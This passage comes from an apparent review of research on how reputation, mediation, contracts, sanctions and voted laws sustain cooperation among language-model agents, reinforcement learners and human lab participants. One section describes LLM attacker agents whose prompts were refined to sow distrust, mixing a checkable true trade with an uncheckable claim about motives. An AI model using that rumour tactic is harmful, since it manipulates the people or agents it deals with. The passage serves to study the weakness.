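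In the simulation, each device had four neighbours on a square grid, whose size the paper gives as 5 × 5 in one place and 50 × 50 in another. The devices chose between sharing and free-riding by imitating neighbours that had higher payoffs, not by reinforcement learning. Without reputation, fewer than 5% ended up sharing, because sharing improved the model less and less as training went on, while the burden of sharing stayed the same. With reputation, nearly all of them shared, and the models' average accuracy rose from about 70% to 82%.

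But the program multiplied each device's gains by a factor that rose with every act of sharing, up to 1.5, and fell with every refusal, down to 0.5. The devices did not use reputations to decide whom to help. A device with the best reputation received 6 for an exchange that would otherwise have earned it 4. In a real network, somebody would have to fund this bonus and measure each device's contribution. The paper proposes comparing the combined model with and without that device's update, which requires access to everyone's updates. The experiment is therefore better evidence for subsidies than for reputation as a mechanism that agents can operate themselves.

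The method in Song's *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to such a lever. Its agents learn how to judge others from gossip and their own dealings while learning how to act on those judgements. Song reports sustained cooperation in simple games and grid worlds across various networks. The method assumes that the network never changes and that gossip is truthful, so it leaves out the incentive to spread false rumours about a rival.

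### New partners and loopholes

These experiments show that a rule can work for agents that learn under it from the beginning. In most of the experiments, the agents also keep the partners they trained with. The fishery shows why this matters. Suppose a second group of four learns the opposite convention, so that agents 1 and 3 fish on even numbers and agents 2 and 4 on odd ones. If agents 1 and 3 from the first group then join agents 2 and 4 from the second, all four will fish on odd numbers and none on even ones, overloading the stock at every other step even though each has learned to take turns. Song reports that agents trained with the reputation method can adapt to partners that already follow some reputation norm, a harder test than playing only with familiar partners.

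The agents also cannot exploit a loophole if the game lacks the moves it requires. A contract that pays for each cleaned square works as long as agents cannot pollute the river themselves. If they could, a cleaner might dirty the water and then collect payment for cleaning it. Agents in the penalty experiment cannot leave the game to avoid a fine or return under a new name. Agents would not find these loopholes with more training unless the designers added the necessary moves.

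Language-model agents may respond to the same rules differently from reinforcement learners. They start with habits from their training and can read a contract or a list of fines before acting, so they may not need millions of steps to adjust. Most of the models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* contributed even when they had nothing to gain, whereas a learner driven by its own reward would tend to stop. Such models might avoid a collapse that independent learners fall into, but payments or fines that change those learners' behaviour might have little effect on them.

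## Experiments with language-model agents

Much of the research on how language models share a resource builds on a simulation called GovSim. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, placed five agents, all running on the same model, around a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch. The program then reveals what each agent took and lets them talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but the lake is lost for good if the stock falls below 5 tons. A run lasts twelve months. Two further scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

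The five agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. If one agent takes 20, the lake starts the next month with 80 tons, and the group has to cut its total catch from 50 to 30 to restore the stock. If all five share the cut equally, each loses 4. The greedy agent still comes out 6 tons ahead, while the group as a whole loses 10. Everyone knows who took too much, but the agents cannot fine or exclude anyone, so they can only complain or take more themselves.

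Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, most of them in fifteen runs across the three scenarios. GPT-4o preserved the resource for the full year in eight runs, the most of any model, followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven and GPT-4 Turbo with six. Most of the others never preserved it that long. Groups built on Llama 3 8B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, so each agent collected an average of 20 units instead of the 120 possible over the year.

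Many of these failures seem to come from misunderstanding the stock. When the models chose a catch alone, even the best picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and how often a model did so largely predicted how long its groups survived. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to the agents' memory giving the amount they could take without shrinking the stock, and groups survived four months longer on average. Such a hint should help less with agents that understand the stock and overfish anyway.

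Discussion also helped limit overuse, which rose by 22% among the four most successful models when the agents could not talk. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch, but nothing bound them to it. GovSim is unusual among these experiments because its program did not carry out any agreement.

The agreements were fragile, however. When a selfish newcomer joined groups of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the groups survived in five of fifteen runs instead of eight. A difference of three runs could easily be due to chance, but catches also became much less equal. In one run that went well, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

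Newer models do better, though not reliably. In a replication by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, models trained to reason step by step outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version of the fishery with eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. An agent dies if it can't obtain seven units a round from its catch or savings. The lake could easily feed all five agents in a group, but only 21 of 40 groups reached the twelfth round without a death.

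Reasoning can also reduce cooperation. According to Ng and Shen, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models contributed far less to public goods than older models did. The two findings are compatible because managing a fish stock requires foresight, whereas a model playing a single round of a public goods game mainly has to work out that it earns more by keeping its money.

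### The same six models under different mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms using the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games:

- the milder prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
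- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the lower bidder earns a bonus at the other's expense.

Every model was prompted to maximise its own points. Each combination of model, game and mechanism ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions in total. Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, while under reputation they met new partners every round and saw those partners' past actions. In both cases another round followed with probability 0.8, and the history covered the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanently ending cooperation after any defection is enough to deter defection once the probability of another round reaches 0.5, so selfish agents had enough reason to cooperate.

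Each score below is an average over all four games. It is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. "Selection" means replicator dynamics applied to the mix of models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation: the partner's own record | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Reputation: also the records of the partner's past partners | 0.227 | Not tested |
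| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it reasoned. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, but selection eliminated such agents, so the score fell further. With a mechanism, selection favoured cooperation instead, and the models that became less common were those that used the mechanism badly.

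GPT-4o was the clearest case, scoring only 0.243 under mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate its move. In some games it identified delegating as the best choice whatever the others did, but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". This was less of a problem with contracts, perhaps because the models faced an easier decision once everyone had signed.

The models voted on each other's proposed mediators and contracts and could approve as many as they liked. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, so a group needed only one model that could write a good proposal. The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

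The game's software carried out the winning proposals, so the high scores for contracts and mediation show that models can write and accept good terms, but not that they would keep terms they could break. The repeated games relied much less on the software, which only had to provide an accurate history and prevent partners from leaving. The games were also small, and Willis and colleagues found that cooperation among four agents often disappeared in groups of 64.

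### Why reputation did so badly

In theory, either form of reputation could have sustained cooperation. The models' behaviour suggests several reasons why neither did much.

The models punished defectors but barely rewarded cooperators. If a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80–100% of the time. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so agents had little reason to earn a good record. In their written reasoning, the models often expressed concern about a stranger's intentions but did not mention reciprocity.

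Models other than Gemini also defected 50–100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many of their records began with a defection. In the public goods game, an agent that withholds its contribution to punish a partner who defected also hurts the partner who cooperated.

Adding the records of partners' past partners did not raise the score, although these records should let an agent distinguish a justified refusal from an unprovoked one, which is how second-order norms repair image scoring. The score was slightly lower, but the difference is smaller than the margins of error and does not show that the extra records did harm. Tewolde and colleagues also found more cooperation when they shortened the history. They suggest that the models handle long histories poorly or that their own way of describing the records was at fault, and they recommend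 testing systems that state a social norm explicitly. Their scores compare particular implementations, so a better-designed reputation system might rank higher.

The most important feature may be that agents could not choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect when agents could choose. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents started without any connections. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner, scored the partner between −1 and 1, and decided whether to keep a link to it. The agent could also gossip about the partner to others, who then revised their own opinions and links. Each agent kept its own records, so no central authority assigned reputations.

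With this system, cooperation reached 93% in a prisoner's dilemma, 85% in a voluntary energy-saving programme and 98% in an investment game. Without it, the rates were 9%, 19% and 17%. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, but when agents could gossip without forming reputations, it fell to between 26% and 46%. Cooperative agents ended up in dense clusters, with few links to defectors.

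Ng and Shen tested reputation with and without a change of partners in the same simulated market. Each of their eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and Ng and Shen added four always-defecting programs at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151.

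| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Ng and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Six models in mixed groups, all self-interested | Twenty copies of one model, some prosocial and some self-interested | Eighteen copies of one self-interested model, plus up to sixteen defectors |
| Record | A list of recent actions | A verbal judgement and a score | A public score, besides each agent's own trading history |
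| Choice of partner | None | Agents make and cut links | Agents choose among seven to nine neighbours; with "rewiring", they can also replace neighbours |
| Result without reputation | 0.07 of the possible gain | 9–19% cooperation | Total utility of 1,209 per honest agent |
| Result with reputation | 0.23 or 0.32 of the possible gain | 85–98% cooperation | 1,105 with reputation alone, 1,352 with rewiring as well |

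A partner's record is more useful to an agent that can leave that partner. When agents cannot leave, they can respond to a bad partner only by defecting, which puts a defection on their own record too. An agent that cuts a link harms nobody else and can still cooperate with its other partners. Cutting links also keeps defectors away from cooperators, much as selection removed weak models in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. They did not apply that selection to reputation, because they could not sensibly use it in games with changing partners.

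This explanation fits all three results, but none of the experiments proves it. Ren and colleagues never tested reputation with fixed partners, and they told some of their agents from the start to care about the group, so the clusters could grow from those agents. The system also made each agent write down how others probably saw it, which may have encouraged good behaviour by itself.

Ng and Shen come closest to a direct comparison, but they ran each condition only once, so the 9% shortfall with reputation alone could be chance. It could also reflect how little the score added, since agents already remembered all their own trades and could publicly accuse cheats. The score was also too lenient on newcomers. They started with a perfect 1, and each trade moved the score only a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, so a newcomer that defected in its first five trades would still have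 had a score of 0.59. A system that made newcomers earn their standing, as Friedman and Resnick's dues do, would have offered more protection.

In all three experiments, the software kept every agent's identity fixed, so an excluded agent could not return under a new name. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a study of fraud and price collapse in markets of language-model agents, points out that such agents can easily take on new identities outside a simulation.

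### Mediated trades and negotiated contracts

Mediation did best in the same market. The agents voted at the start on the design of a software mediator, then chose whether to use it for each trade. If both sides used it, the mediator exchanged the goods and neither could cheat.

| Condition | Total utility per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Rewiring with reputation | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 1,288 |
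| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Reputation alone | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay for | 685 |

The market with only communication never collapsed, even when nearly half its members always defected. Utility fell by about a tenth between the first fifty rounds and the last. The ranking therefore shows how well each rule served agents in a market that could survive without it, but gives little evidence of whether the rules can rescue a market from collapse.

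Contracts did much worse in this market than in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, probably because they took more work to set up. In those experiments, a group voted on one contract and then played under it. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract with each partner, whereas using the mediator took only one extra action per trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades in the market with contracts, compared with 12,563 in the market with communication only. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, although each breach meant paying the victim a penalty of 6, twice the value of a unit of goods.

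The regulator, the adjudicator and the sanctions could all penalise agents that had never agreed to them, so they acted as enforcers. Sanctions let an agent give up 1 unit of utility to destroy 3 of another's, yet this power did not produce a good result. Ng and Shen attribute this to free-riding, in which agents left the punishing to others. But unused sanctions would have left the market roughly as it was, and in the first fifty rounds, before any of the programmed defectors arrived, utility was already 41% lower than with communication only. It seems more likely that honest agents punished one another or became afraid to trade.

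Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with defectors that ran on the same language model as the honest agents. They improved the attackers' instructions over six versions. The most harmful version reduced honest agents' utility by 13%, mainly by damaging relationships that the mediator could not protect. An attacker would mention a real trade that the victim could check, then add an uncheckable claim about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Trades between honest agents fell by 29% in the fifty rounds after the first attackers arrived.

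The mediator made each trade safe but could not make agents want to trade. Still, the size of the damage is uncertain. The first version of the attack appeared to *raise* honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these clumsy attackers were useful as extra trading partners. Alternatively, single runs may vary this much by chance, in which case the only clear results are mediation's lead and the poor performance of complaints and sanctions.

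### Promises that stop a bank run

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) tested binding commitments in settings where agents can destroy a shared institution by trying to protect themselves. In the first, fifteen depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank pays from its cash first and then has to sell assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakens it for those who stay. In the second, eight creditors decide whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets mature later. In the third, fifteen backers have to pledge at least fourteen units before a project can start.

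A bank run differs from a social dilemma in that an agent that expects the others to stay has no reason to leave, because depositors who stay earn a return if the bank survives. The group therefore has a good attractor as well as a bad one. A commitment only has to keep the group on the good side of the tipping point, whereas in a social dilemma it has to overcome a permanent temptation to free-ride.

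Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of voluntary commitment:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or founder offers agents money to promise not to leave. An agent that accepts cannot withdraw from the deal before it ends.
- **Central agreements.** The same central party asks for promises without paying for them. Agents can leave after one round's notice.
- **Coalitions.** The depositors, creditors or backers organise themselves. Members can see how much the coalition has committed and can vote to show the total to outsiders. They can leave after giving notice, but cannot return.

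Seven models played five runs under each condition, which gives 35 runs per cell:

| | Banks that survived | Borrowers that repaid | Projects that started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 8 (23%) | 6 (17%) | 27 (77%) |
| Paid commitments | 19 (54%) | 18 (51%) | 34 (97%) |
| Central agreements | 25 (71%) | 22 (63%) | 30 (86%) |
| Coalitions | 26 (74%) | 20 (57%) | 30 (86%) |

All three mechanisms helped, but coalitions and central agreements had similar results. Coalitions saved one more bank and two fewer borrowers than central agreements did. Coalitions had a clearer lead in bank runs when measured by participants' total payoff, reaching 0.74 of the possible range against 0.62, while central agreements led in debt, with 0.63 against 0.56. These gaps are small compared with the differences between models. With coalitions, the two GPT models saved the bank in one of their ten combined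 runs, while the other five models saved it in all 25 of theirs.

Paid commitments launched the most projects but never produced the highest total payoff. The bank had to promise payments sparingly because they counted as its debts. It also owed the money only if it survived, so depositors who feared a collapse, whom it most needed to persuade, would have seen little value in the offer. But payments made a large difference for one model, Claude Sonnet, which launched the project in all five runs with them and in none of its fifteen runs without them.

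Runs succeeded more often when agents committed funds early. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed no more than 10%. A public tally of commitments can also reassure agents that have not joined a coalition. Towards the end of a bank run, these agents reported a withdrawal probability of about 20%, compared with 53% for agents in the condition without a mechanism. One depositor reported a probability of only 5%, citing the certified total of commitments and the absence of withdrawals.

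These comparisons do not prove that early promises caused the success, because models that trust the bank may both commit sooner and be less likely to withdraw. Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation. Their design cannot fully separate the two from the effect of binding, because agents without a mechanism could neither talk nor see what others had promised. A condition with visible but non-binding pledges would show how much of the gain came from information alone.

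The simulation software enforced every commitment. It blocked withdrawals of committed funds and certified the totals agents disclosed, so nobody could lie about them. The coalitions were "participant-led" only in that agents decided whether to join. Depositors who organised themselves in the real world would have to get the bank, or some other device they all trusted, to freeze their accounts within the first few rounds of a panic.

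### Leaders and laws

Groups can also choose a leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with elected leaders, unelected leaders and no leader. Rehm describes the set-up as a GovSim fishery in which leaders steer the discussion but each agent still chooses its own catch, so a leader cannot compel anyone. Groups with elected leaders had the highest welfare and survived best. They most often elected agents that aimed to maximise the group's reward. Elections may therefore work mainly by selecting agents that already have this aim, in which case they would help less in a population without such agents.

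In Rehm's experiment, agents govern through laws instead. After each harvest, they can propose rules written as short computer programs. These rules may limit catches, impose fines, move money or expel members. The simulator tests each proposal, shows voters a preview of its effects, and carries out every law that wins a majority. Laws also bind the agents who voted against them, so the group controls an enforcer, in this case the simulator.

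When the lake could feed everyone, 30 of 40 groups (75%) with self-government finished without a starvation death, compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without it. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In a second version, where the lake's capacity fell to 65, only 5% of groups succeeded, with or without laws. In a third, where it fell to 56, 2.5% succeeded with laws and none without. The groups in the energy commons of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also failed once demand exceeded regrowth.

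In the harshest version, a full lake of 56 units yields 28 per round, but five agents need 35, so the lake alone cannot feed all five, however restrained they are. Four agents need exactly 28, so a group that expelled one member early enough could live off a full lake indefinitely.

The agents often proposed expulsions but almost never passed them. Across all three versions, 17% of proposals were bills whose preview named the agents to be removed. Only 1.6% of these bills passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. In the harshest version, most of the bills that named agents for removal targeted at least two. The agents that would have been removed rarely voted for such a bill, and most of those that would have stayed did not vote for it either.

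Three changes to the harshest version show what else held the groups back:

| Change | Groups without a starvation death |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |
| Agents reason at length before proposing and voting | 27.5% |
| The treasury starts with 100 units | 27.5% |

All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning shrank their membership, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members by sharing out the money. The treasury's 100 units should have been enough for every group, because a group that keeps the lake full falls short by 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game. Most groups still failed because many agents continued to overfish and the money stayed in the treasury unless a law released it.

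Rehm also took an expulsion law that one group had passed and put variants of it to a vote outside the game. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the expulsion would take effect at once and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when it would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects. Misunderstanding does not explain the difference, since two thirds of voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their own words, and showing them the full program did not close the gap.

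In a separate set of votes under severe scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. If agents' consent distinguishes an executing device from an enforcer, whoever writes the ballot has considerable influence over which one a group gets.

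## Laboratory experiments with people

In these experiments, people usually play for money at computers, and the experimenter's software counts contributions, collects fines and pays out what participants promise each other. Participants can therefore trust the software completely to carry out the rules. They also have motives that most of the theory leaves out, such as a willingness to lose money to punish a cheat.

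### Giving a little less than the others

Contributions in repeated public goods games usually decline over time. One explanation is that participants gradually learn that they earn more by withholding. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to *imperfect conditional cooperation*. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than they do.

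This preference can erode cooperation even if nobody is a free-rider. Suppose the members of a large group start by giving an average of 10 of their 20 units, and everyone then gives 90% of the previous round's average. By the tenth round, the average is 3.9. In a second group, one person in ten never gives anything, and the rest exactly match the previous average. The average again falls by a tenth each round, so a public tally of total contributions would not distinguish this group from the first if they were the same size and started at the same average. The second group could recover by identifying and excluding its free-riders, but the first has nobody to exclude and needs a rule that stops people from giving less than the previous average.

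### Covenants and swords

Hobbes held that promises are mere words unless somebody with a sword stands behind them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in a common-pool game. They compared three arrangements:

- **Talk alone.** Participants could communicate, either once or repeatedly.
- **Sanctions alone.** They could repeatedly penalise one another.
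- **Talk followed by sanctions.** They communicated once and could then penalise one another repeatedly.

The design separates the effect of an agreement from the effect of enforcing it, which the bank-run experiment of Fu and colleagues could not fully do. Ostrom and colleagues conclude that self-governance is possible, whereas political theorists commonly assume that people facing strong temptations need an external agent to enforce their commitments. The participants decided whom to penalise, but the experimenter gave them the power to do so, and a fisher who wants to fine a neighbour has to collect the fine some other way.

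In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that participants in a public goods game punished free-riders heavily, although punishing was costly and brought the punisher no material benefit. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more others punished them. In the published version of the study, participants contributed very little when they could not punish, and between 50% and 95% of what they had when they could.

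Purely self-interested players would leave punishment to others, and because of this second-order free riding, the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. The result therefore depends on motives that reinforcement learners lack unless someone supplies them. Language models may have learned to imitate these motives, but in Ng and Shen's market of language-model agents, costly sanctions produced the worst outcome of any rule they tried.

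### Punishing the generous

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished only low contributors, while others punished high contributors just as much. In some places, this punishment of high contributors, called *antisocial punishment*, cancelled the benefit of sanctions.

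A later chapter, *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, describes student groups at both ends of the range. Those in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly began to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial share of participants paid to punish people more generous than themselves, even though that generosity also benefited the punishers.

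The ten-player public goods game shows how misdirected punishment undermines a rule. Withholding a unit gains a player 0.7. Suppose that punishing someone takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, and that a player who withholds is punished with probability p and a contributor with probability q. Contributing then pays if

3(p − q) > 0.7,

so p has to exceed q by more than 23 percentage points. Good aim is not enough if punishment is rare. A group that punishes 10% of defectors and no contributors doesn't make contributing worthwhile, whereas one that punishes 60% of defectors and 30% of contributors does. But even when everyone contributes, punishment destroys an average of 1.2 per player in each round, which cuts their payoff from 3 to 1.8. If the group punishes both kinds of player equally often, nobody has a reason to contribute and the losses continue.

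Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They concluded that opportunities to punish benefit a society only if it also has strong social norms of cooperation. The finding is a correlation across 16 groups, so it can't show that changing the norms would change the amount of antisocial punishment.

Schmid and colleagues' simulated learners also fined cooperators, but under a rule that gave the fine to the punisher. A designer could remove that incentive by destroying the money. In the human experiments, punishers paid to punish, so the same change would not have helped. A test of peer punishment among artificial agents should count penalties against cooperators separately, because a high total could come from punishing either defectors or cooperators.

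### Reputation earned in one game and spent in another

People can also penalise a free-rider by refusing a favour, which saves the person refusing money. A feature by the Max Planck Society describes an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski in which students received five euros each and could give money to people who they knew could not repay them. Those who gave a lot also received a lot. According to the feature, it was crucial that everyone could see who was cooperative.

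Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, applied this to a public good. They observe that people and countries often take part in several social games at once, so somebody who lets the group down in one game can lose help in another. *Strategic investment in reputation* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2004) summarises the finding that playing a second game in which a good reputation attracts help can keep cooperation in the public goods game high.

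Suppose the ten players later meet in pairs, where a donor can give a recipient something worth 2. If donors refuse to help anyone they know has withheld a contribution, and help everyone else, withholding gains 0.7 but loses 2q, where q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. Players then do better by contributing if q exceeds 35%. Donors can punish a free-rider this way without cutting their own contributions to the group, which would hurt the other contributors too. The language models in *CoopEval* had no such option in their public goods game. However, donors who refuse to help a free-rider can look like cheats themselves, as they do under image scoring.

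Semmann and colleagues also found that participants changed their strategies in the public goods game depending on the conditions. The paper's title calls this an investment in reputation. People who contribute for this reason may stop once nobody whose opinion matters to them can see the contribution. In that case, cooperation could last only as long as a public record remained in place.

In *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006), the Max Planck Society also reported an experiment in which people could both build a reputation and punish free-riders. They punished rarely and targeted the worst offenders. Given a choice, they preferred a society with both options to the alternatives. Reputation may reduce the waste that punishment causes, although records alone don't stop somebody who wants to punish generous people.

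### All or nothing

A rule that allows no partial contributions stops people from giving slightly less than the others. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested such a rule in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. In each round, every participant names a number k and promises to contribute if at least k people, including themselves, contribute. The software carries out these promises, so nobody can break them.

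Participants can state their terms without knowing what the good is worth to anyone else. In one version of the ten-player game, five players get 0.3 from each contributed unit and the other five get 0.15. A contributor in the first group is better off than if nobody contributed as long as at least four players contribute in total. A contributor in the second group needs at least seven. Players in both groups can state these minimums without revealing the reasons for them. If all ten contribute, each player in the first group gets 3 and each player in the second gets 1.5.

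Reischmann and Oechssler prove, much as Oechssler's later theorem does, that players who choose better responses and avoid exploitable messages can settle only in Pareto-optimal outcomes. The proof gives little information about how quickly people reach those outcomes, so the success of laboratory groups with this family of mechanisms is encouraging. But those groups had at most fifteen members, far fewer than the number of agents that might share an online service.

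In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) extend the mechanism to contributions of any size, with each agent making two conditional offers. However, the extension again lets participants offer slightly less than the others.

### Paying a partner to cooperate

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested Varian's side payments in their simplest form. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, each participant could offer to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation nearly doubled, to two thirds of choices, but self-interested players who understood the game perfectly would have cooperated every time. At the observed rate, both partners would cooperate in only about 44% of pairs if their choices were independent.

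Andreoni and Varian found some evidence that participants' tastes for cooperation and equity also mattered. These tastes can help or hinder a payment scheme, since people who like cooperating need less money to do so, but people who resent an unequal split may reject it even when it would profit them.

The number of options also seems to matter. According to Chen and Gazzale, participants who had more options in an experiment by Hamaguchi and colleagues (2003) played the equilibrium only 20% of the time. Bracht later tested the mechanism in a simpler game, in which participants did not need to guess what the other would do to make their best decision. They cooperated more than people did without the mechanism.

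Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) also tested side payments in the prisoner's dilemma and note that the mechanism needs no regulator. Something must still make the offers binding, and here the experimenter's software did so.

### Rules that people can learn

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, studied when people learn to play the equilibrium of Varian's general compensation mechanism. In this mechanism, a producer and the player it harms each set the other's price per unit.

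The experiments focused on *supermodularity*. A game in which each player makes one choice is supermodular if a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. In such games, many learning methods lead towards equilibrium, as long as the learners give up strategies that keep doing worse than some alternative against everything their opponents have recently played.

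Varian's original mechanism lacks this property. If player 1 announces a high price, player 2 receives a lot for each unit and wants player 1 to produce more, so player 2 announces a low price. A generalised version adds a penalty for player 2 equal to β times the square of the difference between the two prices. Player 1 already pays a similar penalty, scaled by α. Neither penalty changes the equilibrium, because the prices are equal there.

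In the experiment, prices ranged from 0 to 40 and the equilibrium price was 16. From the payoffs, player 2's best reply to a price p₁ is

p₂ = ((β − 20)p₁ + 960)/(β + 40).

With β = 0, this gives 24 − p₁/2, so player 2 should lower its price when player 1 raises its own. At β = 20, player 2 should announce 16 whatever player 1 does. Above 20, the two prices should move in the same direction. The game is therefore supermodular when β is at least 20.

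Chen and Gazzale recruited 324 students for 27 sessions of twelve people. Six students in each session acted as player 1 and six as player 2, and the software paired them at random in each of 60 rounds. There were six combinations of α and β, with four or five sessions for each. The table covers the last twenty rounds of the four conditions in which α was 20:

| β | Best reply if player 1 announces 20 | Player 1's prices between 15 and 17 | Player 2's prices between 15 and 17 | Share of the possible welfare gain |
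|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 18 | 15.9 | 46% | 61% | 81% |
| 20 | 16 | 48% | 58% | 69% |
| 40 | 17 | 44% | 65% | 86% |

The last column rescales the paper's efficiency figures so that 1 means production is efficient and 0 means player 1 produces 500 units, the most the experiment allowed. With that cap but no mechanism, a selfish producer would make all 500. The cap makes the outcome without a mechanism better than it would otherwise be, because an uncapped selfish producer would make 960 units and the harm would exceed the profit.

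The penalty made player 2 about twice as likely to announce a price close to the equilibrium. For player 1, the increase was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Few participants chose the exact equilibrium price, even in the supermodular games. With α and β both at 20, only about a quarter of prices were exactly 16, the equilibrium. Missing it by one lowered player 1's earnings by only about half a cent and player 2's by 1.4 cents.

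People did about as well at β = 18, just below the threshold for supermodularity, as at β = 20, and Chen and Gazzale conclude that a designer need not worry about being well above the threshold. But sessions varied too much to rule out a modest difference. Across the five sessions with β = 20, the share of player 2's prices close to the equilibrium ranged from 22.5% to 90%.

Prices in the supermodular and nearly supermodular games moved towards 16, even though nearly half of all first-round prices were 20 and fewer than 10% were between 15 and 17. If the penalties had only drawn people's attention to matching each other's price, whatever it was, they could have stayed at 20. Further tests showed that a model in which player 2 responds to incentives predicts player 2's choices better than one in which player 2 simply matches.

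A designer can apply this finding without knowing how much harm production causes. The threshold for β depends only on how strongly player 1 reduces production when the price rises, and the result at β = 18 suggests that a rough estimate of this response is enough.

Supermodularity doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A bank run is also supermodular, because each withdrawal makes further withdrawals more attractive. Learners in such a game approach the range between its lowest and highest equilibria, which can include both a stable bank and a failed one. The compensation mechanism avoids this problem because its only subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient.

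### Longer than an afternoon

The sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and in several conditions people were still improving at the end. To estimate what would happen later, Chen and Gazzale fitted a learning model to the data and simulated 500 rounds. With α = 20, player 2's prices were close to the equilibrium 57% of the time for β = 0 and 83–93% for the higher values of β. Most of the improvement came in the first 200 rounds. For this forecast, Chen and Gazzale assumed that people would keep learning in the same way while experimenting less and less.

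In other games, more experience could reduce cooperation. In theory, selfish players defect in a known last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested whether experience makes cooperation unravel in this way. In each session, anonymous participants played twenty ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new random partner. In every round, two cooperators got 5 each, two defectors got 3 each, and a lone defector got 7 while their partner got 1.

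Some resilient participants continued to cooperate and kept cooperation stable in the long run. They can do this by making early defection less profitable. Suppose that resilient players never defect first but stop cooperating after a partner defects, while the others, the opportunists, all start defecting in the same late round. An opportunist who starts one round earlier gains 2 against another opportunist and loses 2 against a resilient player. Starting earlier therefore raises the expected payoff only if fewer than half of the possible partners are resilient.

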